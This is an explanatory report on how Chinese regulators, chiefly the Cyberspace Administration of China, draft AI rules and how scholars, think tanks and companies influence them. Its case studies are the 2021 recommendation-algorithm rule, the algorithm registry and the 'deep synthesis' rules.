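# How technical experts influence AI safety rules in China

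## Who writes AI rules in China, and what kinds of rules there are

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through rules that government agencies write, and only indirectly through laws that its legislature passes. Because the agencies have limited technical staff, much of what goes into the rules comes from law professors, engineers at state research institutes, company researchers and, more recently, people who study the risks of advanced AI. These outside experts supply definitions, tests and sometimes passages of text, but they have no power to decide what the rules say. The rules bind companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public. How much an outside expert can change depends a good deal on which agency drafts the document and on the document's legal rank.

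### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the work on most of China's binding AI rules so far. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), CAC brings an issue to the Communist Party's top bodies and drafts the rule once they approve. It often borrows experts from think tanks attached to other ministries to help write the draft. When the text becomes final, CAC signs up those ministries as co-issuers, which gives them a stake in the rule and makes more people available to enforce it.

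CAC leads partly because its core job is controlling online content, and the first AI systems to alarm the Party were news feeds and deepfakes. It also has political weight, because it doubles as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan calls this "a quite direct line to real power" in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. But when CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the company staff resorted to metaphors. CAC has had several years to learn since then, but that gap explains why it initially needed outside experts.

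The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through subordinate bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests products. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early plans and ethical principles for AI, but has had less to do with domestic regulation since 2023, when a reorganisation made it the office of a Party commission on science. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, covers law enforcement. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently told the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy. This was never announced, but Sheehan heard it in conversations and notes that the commission has been the second signatory on key rules since mid-2023.

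The State Council, which is roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, sit above them all. A national AI law would have to go through them. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would begin preparing one, but *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), written by two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, said in January 2026 that China still had no statute devoted to AI. That April, articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026), an issue of the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The top bodies do set the overall direction, and the agencies usually work out the regulatory detail. In October 2026, for example, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for a system of technical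 monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI, as *Divergent Paths* (China Money Network, 2026) reported.

### From law to voluntary framework

For an expert, getting a sentence into a law is quite different from getting it into a voluntary standard. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, and the State Council issues the regulations that rank just below them. China has no AI statute, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bases its authority over AI on laws and regulations about other subjects. CAC's draft rules on AI companions, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), cite the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and others, along with State Council regulations on network data and on protecting minors online. A company that breaks one of these higher-ranking laws or regulations faces the penalties set there.

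Departmental rules come next, and China regulates AI mainly through them. One or more agencies issue them, usually as a numbered order over the names of their heads. The rule on recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a feed, is typical. CAC released a draft in August 2021 and approved the final version at an internal meeting on 16 November. It issued the rule on 31 December with the agreement of three other bodies, according to the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021).

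The fines in that rule are small for a large platform, and suspension hurts far more. Where a higher law already punishes the conduct, that law applies. Otherwise regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most, under 15,000 dollars), in the translation by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CAC removed fines from its final rule on generative AI, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) by the accounting firm PwC, but kept the power to suspend a service whose provider will not correct a violation.

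Companies also face enforcement campaigns and liability in court. In a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, cyberspace authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Under guidelines that the Supreme People's Court released in September 2026, a provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after being told that its system has produced infringing content, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

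Technical standards rank below these rules and fill in the methods and thresholds they leave open. Companies must follow mandatory national standards, which are marked GB. One of these, GB 45438-2025, sets out how to label AI-generated content, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, expected it to apply to AI companions too. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are officially voluntary, but they stop being voluntary in practice once a regulator starts using them to judge companies.

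National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under CAC's guidance, writes most of the standards on AI safety. It also publishes documents that rank below GB/T standards. One of these, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (February 2024), sets basic requirements for generative AI services but is only a "technical document". The formal rank of these documents is a poor guide to their practical force. CAC requires public AI services to be tested before launch and relies on technical standards for the content of those tests, so a company that ignored the standards would risk its launch.

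Frameworks have no legal force, so a company faces no direct penalty for ignoring one. The best known is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third version in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Sheehan reports that the list of risks in the second version became the roadmap for new batches of standards, so a risk added to the framework may later be included in a test that companies have to pass.

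The table gives the main instruments. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for generating or altering media with AI, deepfakes included.

| Subject | Lead body | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC | Draft August 2021; issued 31 December 2021; in force 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis | CAC | Draft January 2022; issued 25 November 2022; in force 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | CAC | Draft April 2023; issued 10 July 2023; in force 15 August 2023 |
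| Labels on AI-generated content | CAC | In force September 2025 |
| Ethics review of AI research and development | MIIT | Published 2 April 2026 |
| AI companions | CAC | Draft December 2025; issued 10 April 2026; in force 15 July 2026 |
| Digital humans (AI presenters, virtual idols) | CAC | Draft April 2026 |

The dates for the first and third of these rules come from the official orders; the order for the third is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) gives the dates for the deep synthesis rules. The dates for the rules on labelling and digital humans come from *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周. Those for the companion rules come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Lawyers disagree on the date of the ethics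 measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives 20 March, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues, gives 2 April. The earlier date may be when the measures were signed.

The ethics measures differ from the other rules. MIIT issued them with nine other bodies, and they apply to universities and laboratories as well as companies with products on the market. An expert who wants to influence how people build AI, rather than what an app may show its users, may do better to approach MIIT than CAC.

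### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Companies that file an algorithm with CAC must complete an *anquan* self-assessment, and Sheehan notes that the word can be translated as either here. He uses "Safety/Security" for TC260's new working group on AI.

The word *anquan* had a broad meaning before anyone applied it to AI. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 (reprinted in a university handbook, *网络安全法规摘编手册*, 2021) commits the state to defending critical infrastructure against attack (Article 5) and spreading "socialist core values" (Article 6), and treats both as network *anquan*. The generative AI rule, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, has a similar mixture. Article 3 gives development and *anquan* equal weight. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion of the state, and its next clause requires providers to prevent discrimination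 when they design algorithms and choose training data.

The agency's history explains much of this. CAC built its filing system and pre-launch tests to control the content AI systems produce for the public, under the name "content security". According to Sheehan, over roughly the past two years CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents. This helps researchers worried about humans losing control of AI, because CAC could take up that risk by reading "security" more broadly, without a new mandate. AI Safety in China reported that an international relations scholar at Tongji University used a similarly broad reading in 2025, arguing that existential risks from AI are a matter of national security.

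The shared word brings in agencies with little interest in open technical debate. For example, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The word also misleads foreign readers. They need to check what an *anquan* test covers, because a Chinese model that has passed one may have shown only that it avoids forbidden political topics.

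### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan has proposed modeling the whole process as a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and finally the bureaucracies that write the text.

The rule on recommendation algorithms illustrates these layers. The triggering event was the rise of Toutiao, a news app that let an algorithm choose each reader's stories. For ideological reasons, the Party saw this as a threat to its control of the public agenda. Concern about workers then came from the world of ideas. In 2020 a magazine article, which drew on research by Chinese sociologists, infuriated the public by describing how delivery apps' algorithms endangered riders. Within a year, CAC had included a provision on workers' schedules in the rule, which had begun as a means of controlling news.

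Sheehan writes that proposals "pinball" back and forth between the layers of the funnel rather than passing through them in order, and that the process is "often ad hoc". In his own example, officials had already been working on algorithms for some years when the outcry over delivery riders came. He also finds no sign that Xi dictated the details of these rules. Xi sets the direction, and nobody proposes anything that contradicts his stated wishes, but within those limits the debate on AI has been unusually open.

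The model is based on a few CAC rules about online services. It is less clear whether the model fits technical standards or rules that MIIT leads.

### Which experts, and how anyone could know

The term "expert" covers people with very different access. Lawyers and social scientists are the most visible. Sheehan names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University. They provide the legal language and the account of who is being harmed that an agency needs while drafting a rule. Engineers and security specialists, at CAICT or on TC260's committees, matter more later, when someone has to turn a duty such as "prevent discrimination" into a procedure a company can carry out.

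AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, are the newest participants. TC260 admitted Concordia AI to its AI safety working group only in 2026. The categories overlap. Xue Lan, for example, is both a policy scholar and a leading figure in China's association of AI safety institutions. But a law professor's success in getting a clause into a rule is not evidence that a safety researcher could do the same.

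It is hard to prove that any of these experts changed a rule, because most consultation in China goes unpublished. Outsiders rely on interviews, comparisons of drafts with final texts, and experts' accounts of their own role. Even Sheehan, a well-connected specialist, asks readers to treat parts of his account of the bureaucracy as informed speculation.

Comparing drafts is the most solid of these methods, but it shows only that a text changed. PwC wrote that the final generative AI rule had fully absorbed the public's feedback on the draft. That may be right, but other ministries also join a rule between the draft and the final version, and they have their own demands. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) lists the addition of more agencies first among the changes in the final recommendation algorithm rule. If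 a clause softened in those months, a professor, a company or MIIT could have been responsible, and comparing the two texts would not show which.

Experts have a reason to overstate their influence, since it helps their reputations, so their own accounts are more believable about access (who sat on which committee) than about effect. Sheehan uses a stronger method, which he calls reverse engineering. He takes an unusual term or provision in a finished rule and traces it back to the people who used it first. Without an official record, a distinctive phrase with a traceable origin is about the best evidence available. But because he starts from finished rules, the method finds only ideas that were adopted. It misses advice that CAC heard and rejected, and without knowing about that advice, nobody can say how often experts succeed.

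## Closed-door advice and drafting by scholars

Outside experts can influence a Chinese AI rule most directly by helping to write it before the public sees any text. Sheehan, who spoke to some of the advisers, gives the fullest account of how this works at CAC, the internet regulator. His account is most detailed on the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms.

### How CAC drafts a rule

CAC got the Party's approval to regulate recommendation algorithms in December 2020, when the Central Committee put them, along with deepfakes, on a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025. CAC had worked towards this for about three years by disciplining news apps, issuing two cruder rules in late 2019 and asking an industry alliance to study the technology. The scholars who advised CAC in 2021 could affect the rule's content, but the Party had already decided that there would be a rule.

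According to Sheehan, the drafting then goes roughly like this:

1. One of CAC's bureaus takes charge of the draft.
2. The bureau consults outside experts through informal conversations, workshops and reports that it commissions. It asks some of them to write parts of the text.
3. The bureau sends its draft to the other bureaus inside CAC.
4. CAC sends it to other ministries and agencies with an interest in the subject.
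5. CAC publishes the draft and takes written opinions from anyone.
6. CAC revises the text and sends it round the ministries again.
7. CAC issues the final rule, often with some of those ministries as co-signatories.

CAC appears to have followed this order for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, though not necessarily for every rule. Experts may advise at several of these stages, not only the second.

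Other ministries see the text twice, the second time after public comment, but outside experts are not guaranteed a second look. Toner and colleagues note in their translation of the draft that the comment period closed on 26 September 2021. CAC approved the final text on 16 November, which left about seven weeks to read the comments, revise the text and agree on it with three other agencies. An expert with a large new idea had a better chance of getting it adopted before the draft came out in August.

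Sheehan found that a single rule may involve more than one hundred outside experts. Some only offer general ideas or react to a text, while others "take the pen" and draft parts of it. The agency sometimes sets up a formal expert drafting group (专家起草小组), a small team that writes text, or it may just ask individual experts.

The figure of one hundred is weak evidence of how much influence any of them has. With that many advisers, a bureau can nearly always find someone who supports what it already wanted to do. Scholars who write the text have more influence, because everyone who reads the draft later starts from their wording, though the bureau and the other ministries can still strike it out.

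### The lead bureau chooses its advisers

CAC has more than a dozen bureaus, each with its own specialty. The head of a bureau may have a circle of experts from earlier work, or may trust lawyers more than engineers. An expert's chance of being heard therefore depends partly on which bureau CAC assigns the work to.

CAC's final rules do not name the bureau that drafted them. Sheehan infers it from the address for comments on each draft, since the bureau that collects the comments probably wrote the draft. On that evidence, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the rule on generative AI.

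The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law has ties to law schools. In June 2025 it helped organise a forum in Hefei on law and "cyber civilization" with Beijing Normal University, whose law school was among the hosts, according to the university's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025). The forum is evidence of whom the bureau's staff meet, but not of what anyone advised them. An engineer with a proposal for testing AI models would probably have more success with the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, but this is a guess based on that bureau's name and its part in the generative AI rule.

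Outsiders usually can't tell which bureau is in charge until the draft appears, and by then the bureau has already done much of its consulting. The people who know earlier are already in its network.

### Advisers on the public record

CAC occasionally names legal advisers for the whole organisation, but it does not always reveal who advised on a particular rule. Some scholars publicise their advisory work themselves. The best-known is the law professor Zhang Linghan. Her faculty page lists seats on expert committees at the industry ministry (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, and years of advisory work on laws and rules about algorithms, platforms, data and AI. In 2024 she also led the team that wrote a scholars' draft of an AI law.

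Neither of those committee seats is at CAC, but both ministries co-signed the recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules. A seat at either ministry can therefore give a scholar a second chance to influence a rule, when CAC circulates its text within the government. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024) attributes much of China's progress in regulating AI to Zhang's influence. The profile's evidence is her committee seats, advisory work and place as first author of the scholars' draft. This is good evidence of access, but it does not connect her to any clause in a binding rule.

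In an April 2026 article for China Daily, Zhang defended China's "small, fast and targeted" way of regulating AI, but described it as a step towards a more comprehensive legal framework. CAC has been writing small, fast rules since 2021. It is hard to tell from outside whether an adviser like her persuaded the regulator to take this approach, whether the regulator listens to her because she agrees with it, or both.

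Xue Lan of Tsinghua has more senior titles. Brookings lists him as a counselor to the State Council and chair of the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance, and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) still listed him as the committee's director in July 2026. The committee has links to the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2019 it published eight principles for governing AI, and in 2021 it published a set of ethical norms, including one that humans should keep control of AI systems.

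These documents had some effect on CAC's rules, at least on their general language. In March 2022 CAC published a commentary on the recommendation algorithm rule, titled *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* in a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS. According to the commentary, Article 4 of the rule, which covers fairness, openness and similar values, incorporates ethical principles already established in the field. The commentary cites the committee's 2019 text as its Chinese example of such principles. Most advisers don't get such official acknowledgement, but Article 4 is so general that it requires little of companies.

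Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who tries to build AI modelled on the brain, is the closest of these advisers to an AI safety researcher. He became more concerned about the risks of AI around 2016 and later led the team that wrote the Beijing AI Principles. He told TIME (2023) that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". Sheehan lists him with Zhang, Xue and Liang Zheng as academics who shape the debate.

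Advisory titles can also mislead, because a scholar can advise CAC without working on its AI rules. Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, advises CAC and the foreign ministry on international negotiations about cyberspace, according to *Dr Fan Yang*, a profile by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva.

### How delivery riders got into the 2021 rule

Scholars' titles show who had access, but seeing what that access can achieve requires tracing a particular clause. The best-documented example is the clause on workers in the recommendation algorithm rule.

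By 2020 about 6 million riders delivered restaurant meals in Chinese cities, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together held 98 percent of the market. Their machine-learning systems assigned each order and set the expected delivery time, the route and the rider's pay. As the companies competed, they often tuned these systems to cut both delivery times and pay as much as possible. Many riders were rural migrants without proper contracts.

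Sun Ping and other Chinese sociologists of labour had spent years surveying these riders. They developed concepts to describe how algorithms, platforms, workers and customers affect one another, and drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who had written about "algorithms as culture". Sheehan traces the clause back to this research.

In September 2020 Renwu, a magazine under a state-owned publishing house, drew on this research for a long exposé called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The article also included details that academic papers lack, such as the story of a rider who set off a few seconds before the light turned green and died under a bus. Another rider, already late with his own order, did not stop. The article spread across Chinese social media, and the public turned against the two companies.

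Ele.me responded with a button that let customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators dismissed both changes as cosmetic. A leading television anchor demanded that the platforms treat riders as "people, not machines". Newspapers tied to different parts of the bureaucracy proposed different remedies, as some called for changes to the algorithms and others for resetting the contracts between the platforms and the riders.

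The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, and CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidance on food delivery. The agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to use a "moderate" one instead. The guidance also covered minimum incomes and insurance.

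CAC published its draft rule on 27 August, and Article 17 already contained the clause on workers. (Sheehan dates the clause to August in one place but mistakenly lists it among the additions made after the draft in another.) Article 17 would have required companies that dispatch workers to improve their algorithms for allocating orders, pay, working time and rewards, and it referred in general terms to protecting workers' rights. The final version, Article 20, lists pay, rest and holidays among those rights.

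The clause on riders came from the closed stage before the public comment period, when CAC was talking to its experts and to other agencies.

### What the scholars contributed

Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry over it prompted the clause. Their account deserves some weight because they credited a magazine rather than themselves. But Sheehan does not name them, so nobody can check what they said against what they did.

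The timing supports them. The sociologists had been studying riders for years, and riders had been going on strike more often, but no such rule had followed. Within a year of the article, the State Council and CAC produced a statement, a set of guidelines and a draft rule that all dealt with delivery algorithms. If research had been enough, the clause could have come sooner, but it came only after millions of people became angry in September 2020. CAC notices such anger more than most agencies do because it monitors and censors online discussion.

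The sociologists' work still mattered, because public anger alone does not tell a regulator what to do. People could have blamed reckless riders, greedy companies or bad employment contracts, and some newspapers wanted to start with the contracts. The sociologists and the magazine Renwu blamed the system that set delivery times and pay. That diagnosis suited CAC, which had no particular role in labour law but was already writing a rule about algorithms. The clause requires companies to fix much the same functions that Renwu had described.

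The July guidance weakens the case for expert influence at the drafting stage, though. By August the State Council had already asked for better delivery algorithms, and CAC had signed guidelines to the same effect. An adviser who proposed a clause on workers that summer was asking for something the government already supported. Some of the same advisers may also have worked on the July documents, but there is no public evidence that they did.

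Most likely, public pressure got riders included in the rule and scholars explained what was wrong. Drafting advisers may have chosen the words. A researcher today who has documented a problem well, but without public anger about it, is in the same position as the sociologists before September 2020.

The clause is also weaker than its fame suggests, because regulators cannot enforce it with the rule's own fines. Article 32 requires them to handle violations under other laws and rules, so the clause's force depends on labour law and on whoever enforces that law.

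The delivery companies did react. Sheehan heard from a manager of engineers at one of them, in July 2022, that changes to its delivery algorithm were now a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. It is unclear whether riders are better off, and anecdotal evidence suggests that their work remains gruelling and insecure. In May 2025 CAC was still promising closer oversight of recommendation algorithms after a campaign the year before, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). The remaining faults it mentioned, though, concerned how the services worked and the quality of the recommended content.

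The state acted on what professors and a state-owned magazine said about riders' problems, but riders could not have taken the same route. Police often detained the leaders of their strikes. In January 2021 a rider for Ele.me set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser.

### What other agencies changed

The clause on competition, by contrast, can be explained without any input from outside scholars. In the final rule, Article 15 forbids companies to use algorithms to unreasonably restrict other online services, to disrupt them, or to engage in monopolistic or unfair competition. The market regulator had not signed the draft but signed the final version, and between 2020 and 2022 it was running a campaign against the large platforms. Sheehan concludes that the article most likely came from the market regulator. Graham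 Webster, who summarised the changes for the English translation of the final rule, also thought the article likely reflected the agency's role.

Even here, the change was smaller than it looks. Article 13 of the draft already banned "self-preferencing" (favouring one's own products) and improper competition, alongside other practices such as fake likes. The final rule covers competition in a separate, broader article, Article 15, but drops the word "self-preferencing". The draft also let CAC fine companies for improper competition under the rule itself, whereas the final version leaves violations of Article 15 to the relevant agencies to handle under existing law. The market regulator may have wanted to keep competition cases under its own statutes, which would explain the change, but neither agency has confirmed this.

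The competition clause is a useful contrast to the one on workers because the evidence for its origin is so simple. An agency joined, and a clause in its field grew. For most of the other changes between August and December 2021 there is no such clue:

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final rule, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | No requirement | Companies must set up a system for it |
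| Labels that companies attach to users | No discriminatory or biased labels | Ban removed |
| Varying recommendations and making ranking rules clearer | Required | Encouraged |
| Fake news | No specific ban | Companies may not generate it |
| Older users | No provision | Services must meet their needs and help protect them from fraud |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The loss of the ban on discriminatory labels would matter most to a scholar who had argued for it. Any scholar who had got the ban included during the closed stage lost it in the final few months and had no right to an explanation, whoever removed it.

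Ethics review may have come from the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry released its own draft on the ethics of science and technology in July 2021, a month before CAC's draft, with AI as one of three priority fields, according to Sheehan. It never signed the algorithm rule, so any influence would have been indirect. The idea originated outside China. European and American researchers had earlier proposed ethics reviews, audits of algorithms and an off switch for recommendations, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary from 2022.

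### Where the algorithm registry came from

The rule's algorithm registry is still in use, though most of the arguments about the rest of the rule have ended. Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file information about them within ten working days of launching the service, including the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, because each algorithm needs its own. The registry was already in CAC's draft of August 2021, so it too came from the closed-door stage or something earlier.

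The earliest public call Sheehan could find for an algorithm registry came from Liu Deliang, a legal scholar. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. At a forum of internet policy experts on the scandal, Liu argued for a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Without it, he said, neither the public nor regulators could know whether the company had tampered with results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper Legal Daily that companies should have to disclose their algorithms publicly so that society could monitor them.

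Liu's early proposal does not prove that CAC got the idea from him. Five years passed between the forum and the rule, and no one has shown a link between his proposal and the people who drafted the rule.

There is more direct evidence that China's registry drew on a foreign example. During CAC's consultations on the rule, one expert pointed to a new directory in New York City, where the mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions. The directory described what each algorithm did and what data it used. One entry covered a model for assessing teachers by comparing their students' results with predictions. The public part of China's registry looks quite similar. CAC therefore heard about a specific idea during its consultations, which no one can show for Liu's proposal, but this does not show that CAC acted on it.

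CAC may have needed neither of them to think of a registry. Chinese authorities have long kept registries, on subjects ranging from construction projects to the colours of cars. The agency that later became MIIT set up one for non-commercial websites, and CAC created its own for blockchain services in 2019. A registry was an obvious way for officials used to this practice to deal with algorithms. Experts were perhaps more useful in suggesting what the entries should contain and in making the idea respectable by showing that an American city did something similar.

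The finished registry also differs from both models. New York's directory was for algorithms that the government uses, so that citizens could watch their officials. China's covers private companies, and most of the information goes to the state. The first entries, which CAC released in August 2022, gave only a short, non-technical description of each algorithm. The manual for companies shows that CAC asks for much more in private, including the datasets behind the algorithm and whether the input data contain biometric or identity information.

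Liu had asked for a way for the public to check on companies. According to commentary that CAC published in March 2022, which CSIS translated, the filing system is meant to collect information, make some of it public and encourage companies to govern themselves. From 2023, officials began to withhold acceptance of filings for generative AI until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, so registration worked more like a licence and let CAC decide which models the public could use.

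## Industry alliances, state think tanks and company research institutes

CAC consulted the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) about recommendation algorithms in early 2019, well before any scholar started drafting the 2021 rule. AIIA is a body of companies, universities and state institutes. A regulator uses a group like this when it is worried about a technology but doesn't yet know what it could reasonably demand of companies. The group collects examples, runs tests and tries out requirements as voluntary pledges, some of which the regulator can later make binding.

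Several ministries prompted the alliance's creation in 2017, and MIIT's think tank, CAICT, leads it in practice. Many participants have commercial interests. In June 2026, for example, CAICT began setting up an AIIA working group on token services (tokens are the units of text by which AI companies usually bill). Its 22 partners included Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big state telecom operators, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for industrial security.

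### The committee of 2019

In early 2019 CAC was worried about the news apps and, more recently, about face-swapped videos. In February a user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television series in which he had replaced one famous actress's face with another's. The clip went viral and started an argument about copyright and actors' incomes. He took it down within two days and apologised.

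CAC told the alliance to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study the role of AI in online content. CAICT, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it jointly, with Shi Lin, a CAICT director, in charge. The committee got little publicity, and Sheehan pieced together its first year from a slide deck the alliance posted on its website in 2020.

The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and the large platforms on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security" (using AI to find illegal or harmful content). The work on content security produced detection tools and standards rather than ideas for regulating AI.

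For recommendation algorithms, the committee wrote a self-discipline pledge in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". It also drafted technical requirements for algorithms in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance had turned these drafts into a test, with a certificate for "trustworthy" recommendation systems in news. A certificate gives a company an idea of where regulation is heading and helps it sell to government buyers, though it doesn't fully protect the company from regulators. CAICT and the alliance certify many kinds of AI products, including turnstiles with facial recognition.

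The committee knew less about deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting them, and to add recommendations. It also drafted methods for evaluating detection software and built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos, though little is known about the prototype.

It is hard to say how much of this ended up in binding rules. The pledge mentioned users' right to choose, and the 2021 rule let users switch recommendations off. But in its December 2019 rule on online content, CAC had already told platforms to respect users' choices, without explaining what that meant. CAC had commissioned the committee, so the idea could have come from the regulator. In May 2019, the wider alliance released a draft pledge with similar promises for the whole AI industry and invited public comments for a month. New America's *Translation* (2019)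 described its contents as relatively general.

CAC didn't wait for the committee before regulating deepfakes. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and commentators criticised it over privacy and misinformation. By November CAC and two other agencies had issued a rule that banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. The rule's deepfake provisions didn't make clear which applications they covered, and Sheehan calls them "likely a slapdash response" to Zao. The committee asked companies for examples two months after the rule was issued, too late to inform it, though the examples could have helped with the more detailed rule that CAC issued in 2022.

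### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

The 2022 rule regulates "deep synthesis" (深度合成), a term that Tencent introduced to Chinese debates on AI only in 2020. Tencent owns China's dominant messaging app, WeChat, as well as streaming platforms, a film studio and very successful online games, so it had a strong commercial interest in AI-generated media and in keeping the state from regulating all of it as fakery.

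In May 2020 Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy think tank, published a report on AI-generated content. Its researchers called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for the whole field, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. They described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, discussed fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American and European bills on deepfakes. They accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but argued that the technology was no threat to world order and that governments should not rush to regulate it.

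This was convenient for Tencent, but Sheehan thinks the researchers had a point, because people in Chinese policy circles were using "deepfake" for many things that weren't fakes.

Tencent Research Institute kept promoting the term "deep synthesis". In July 2020 it published *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典* (2020), whose headline announced that the Civil Code covered deep synthesis for the first time. Legislators had proposed the clause two months after the Face Change Bro affair. It bans using information technology to violate people's rights to their own likeness through fabrication, and Tencent was applying its own label to it. The same month, *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* (Hao, 2020) reported on a Tencent white paper that defended deepfake technology as creative and urged regulators to "be prudent".

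The new term then reached the regulator, but nobody outside knows how. These are the dated steps:

| Date | Who | Term |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Tencent Research Institute | Proposes "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media |
| December 2020 | Central Committee of the Party | Calls for regulation of "deepfakes" |
| January 2022 | CAC, in its draft rule | "Deep synthesis"; "deepfake" appears only in an accompanying article |

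CAC therefore changed its term for the subject in 2021 or shortly before, although the Party's instructions to it used the old one. Sheehan considers two explanations. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed CAC to adopt the new term, or the term may have spread among people working on policy until the drafters adopted it. The institute's article on the Civil Code fits the second explanation slightly better, because it shows Tencent promoting the term in public, but its lobbyists could also have been pressing CAC at the time.

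The evidence that the term came from Tencent is still much stronger than the evidence for most claims about expert influence in China, because officials are unlikely to have come up with the same unusual phrase by chance.

### Whether the new term widened the rule

Tencent got its term into the rule, but CAC regulated more strictly than the company had asked. Under the final text, companies must review both users' requests and the system's output, put a digital watermark in everything they generate, and add a visible label if the content could mislead people. If a tool edits someone's face or other biometric features, the company must remind the user to get that person's consent. Services that could affect national security or "the nation's image" need a security assessment. Companies that only supply the technology to others must also carry out assessments and file with the algorithm registry.

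The rule also covers far more than face-swapping. CAC defined deep synthesis as the use of algorithms such as deep learning to generate or edit text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Tencent's researchers wanted to show that the technology had many harmless uses, but they may have given CAC a longer list of things to regulate. Sheehan suggests that their report may have helped make the rule broader but somewhat less severe.

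Tencent's influence on the breadth of CAC's rule is conjecture. The timing fits, since the 2019 rule dealt only with audio and video and the Party's 2020 instructions only with deepfakes. But CAC may have been planning a broad rule anyway. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that writes fluent text, in June 2020, so officials could have known about machine-written text without Tencent. Settling the question would require an early CAC draft or an account from one of the drafters.

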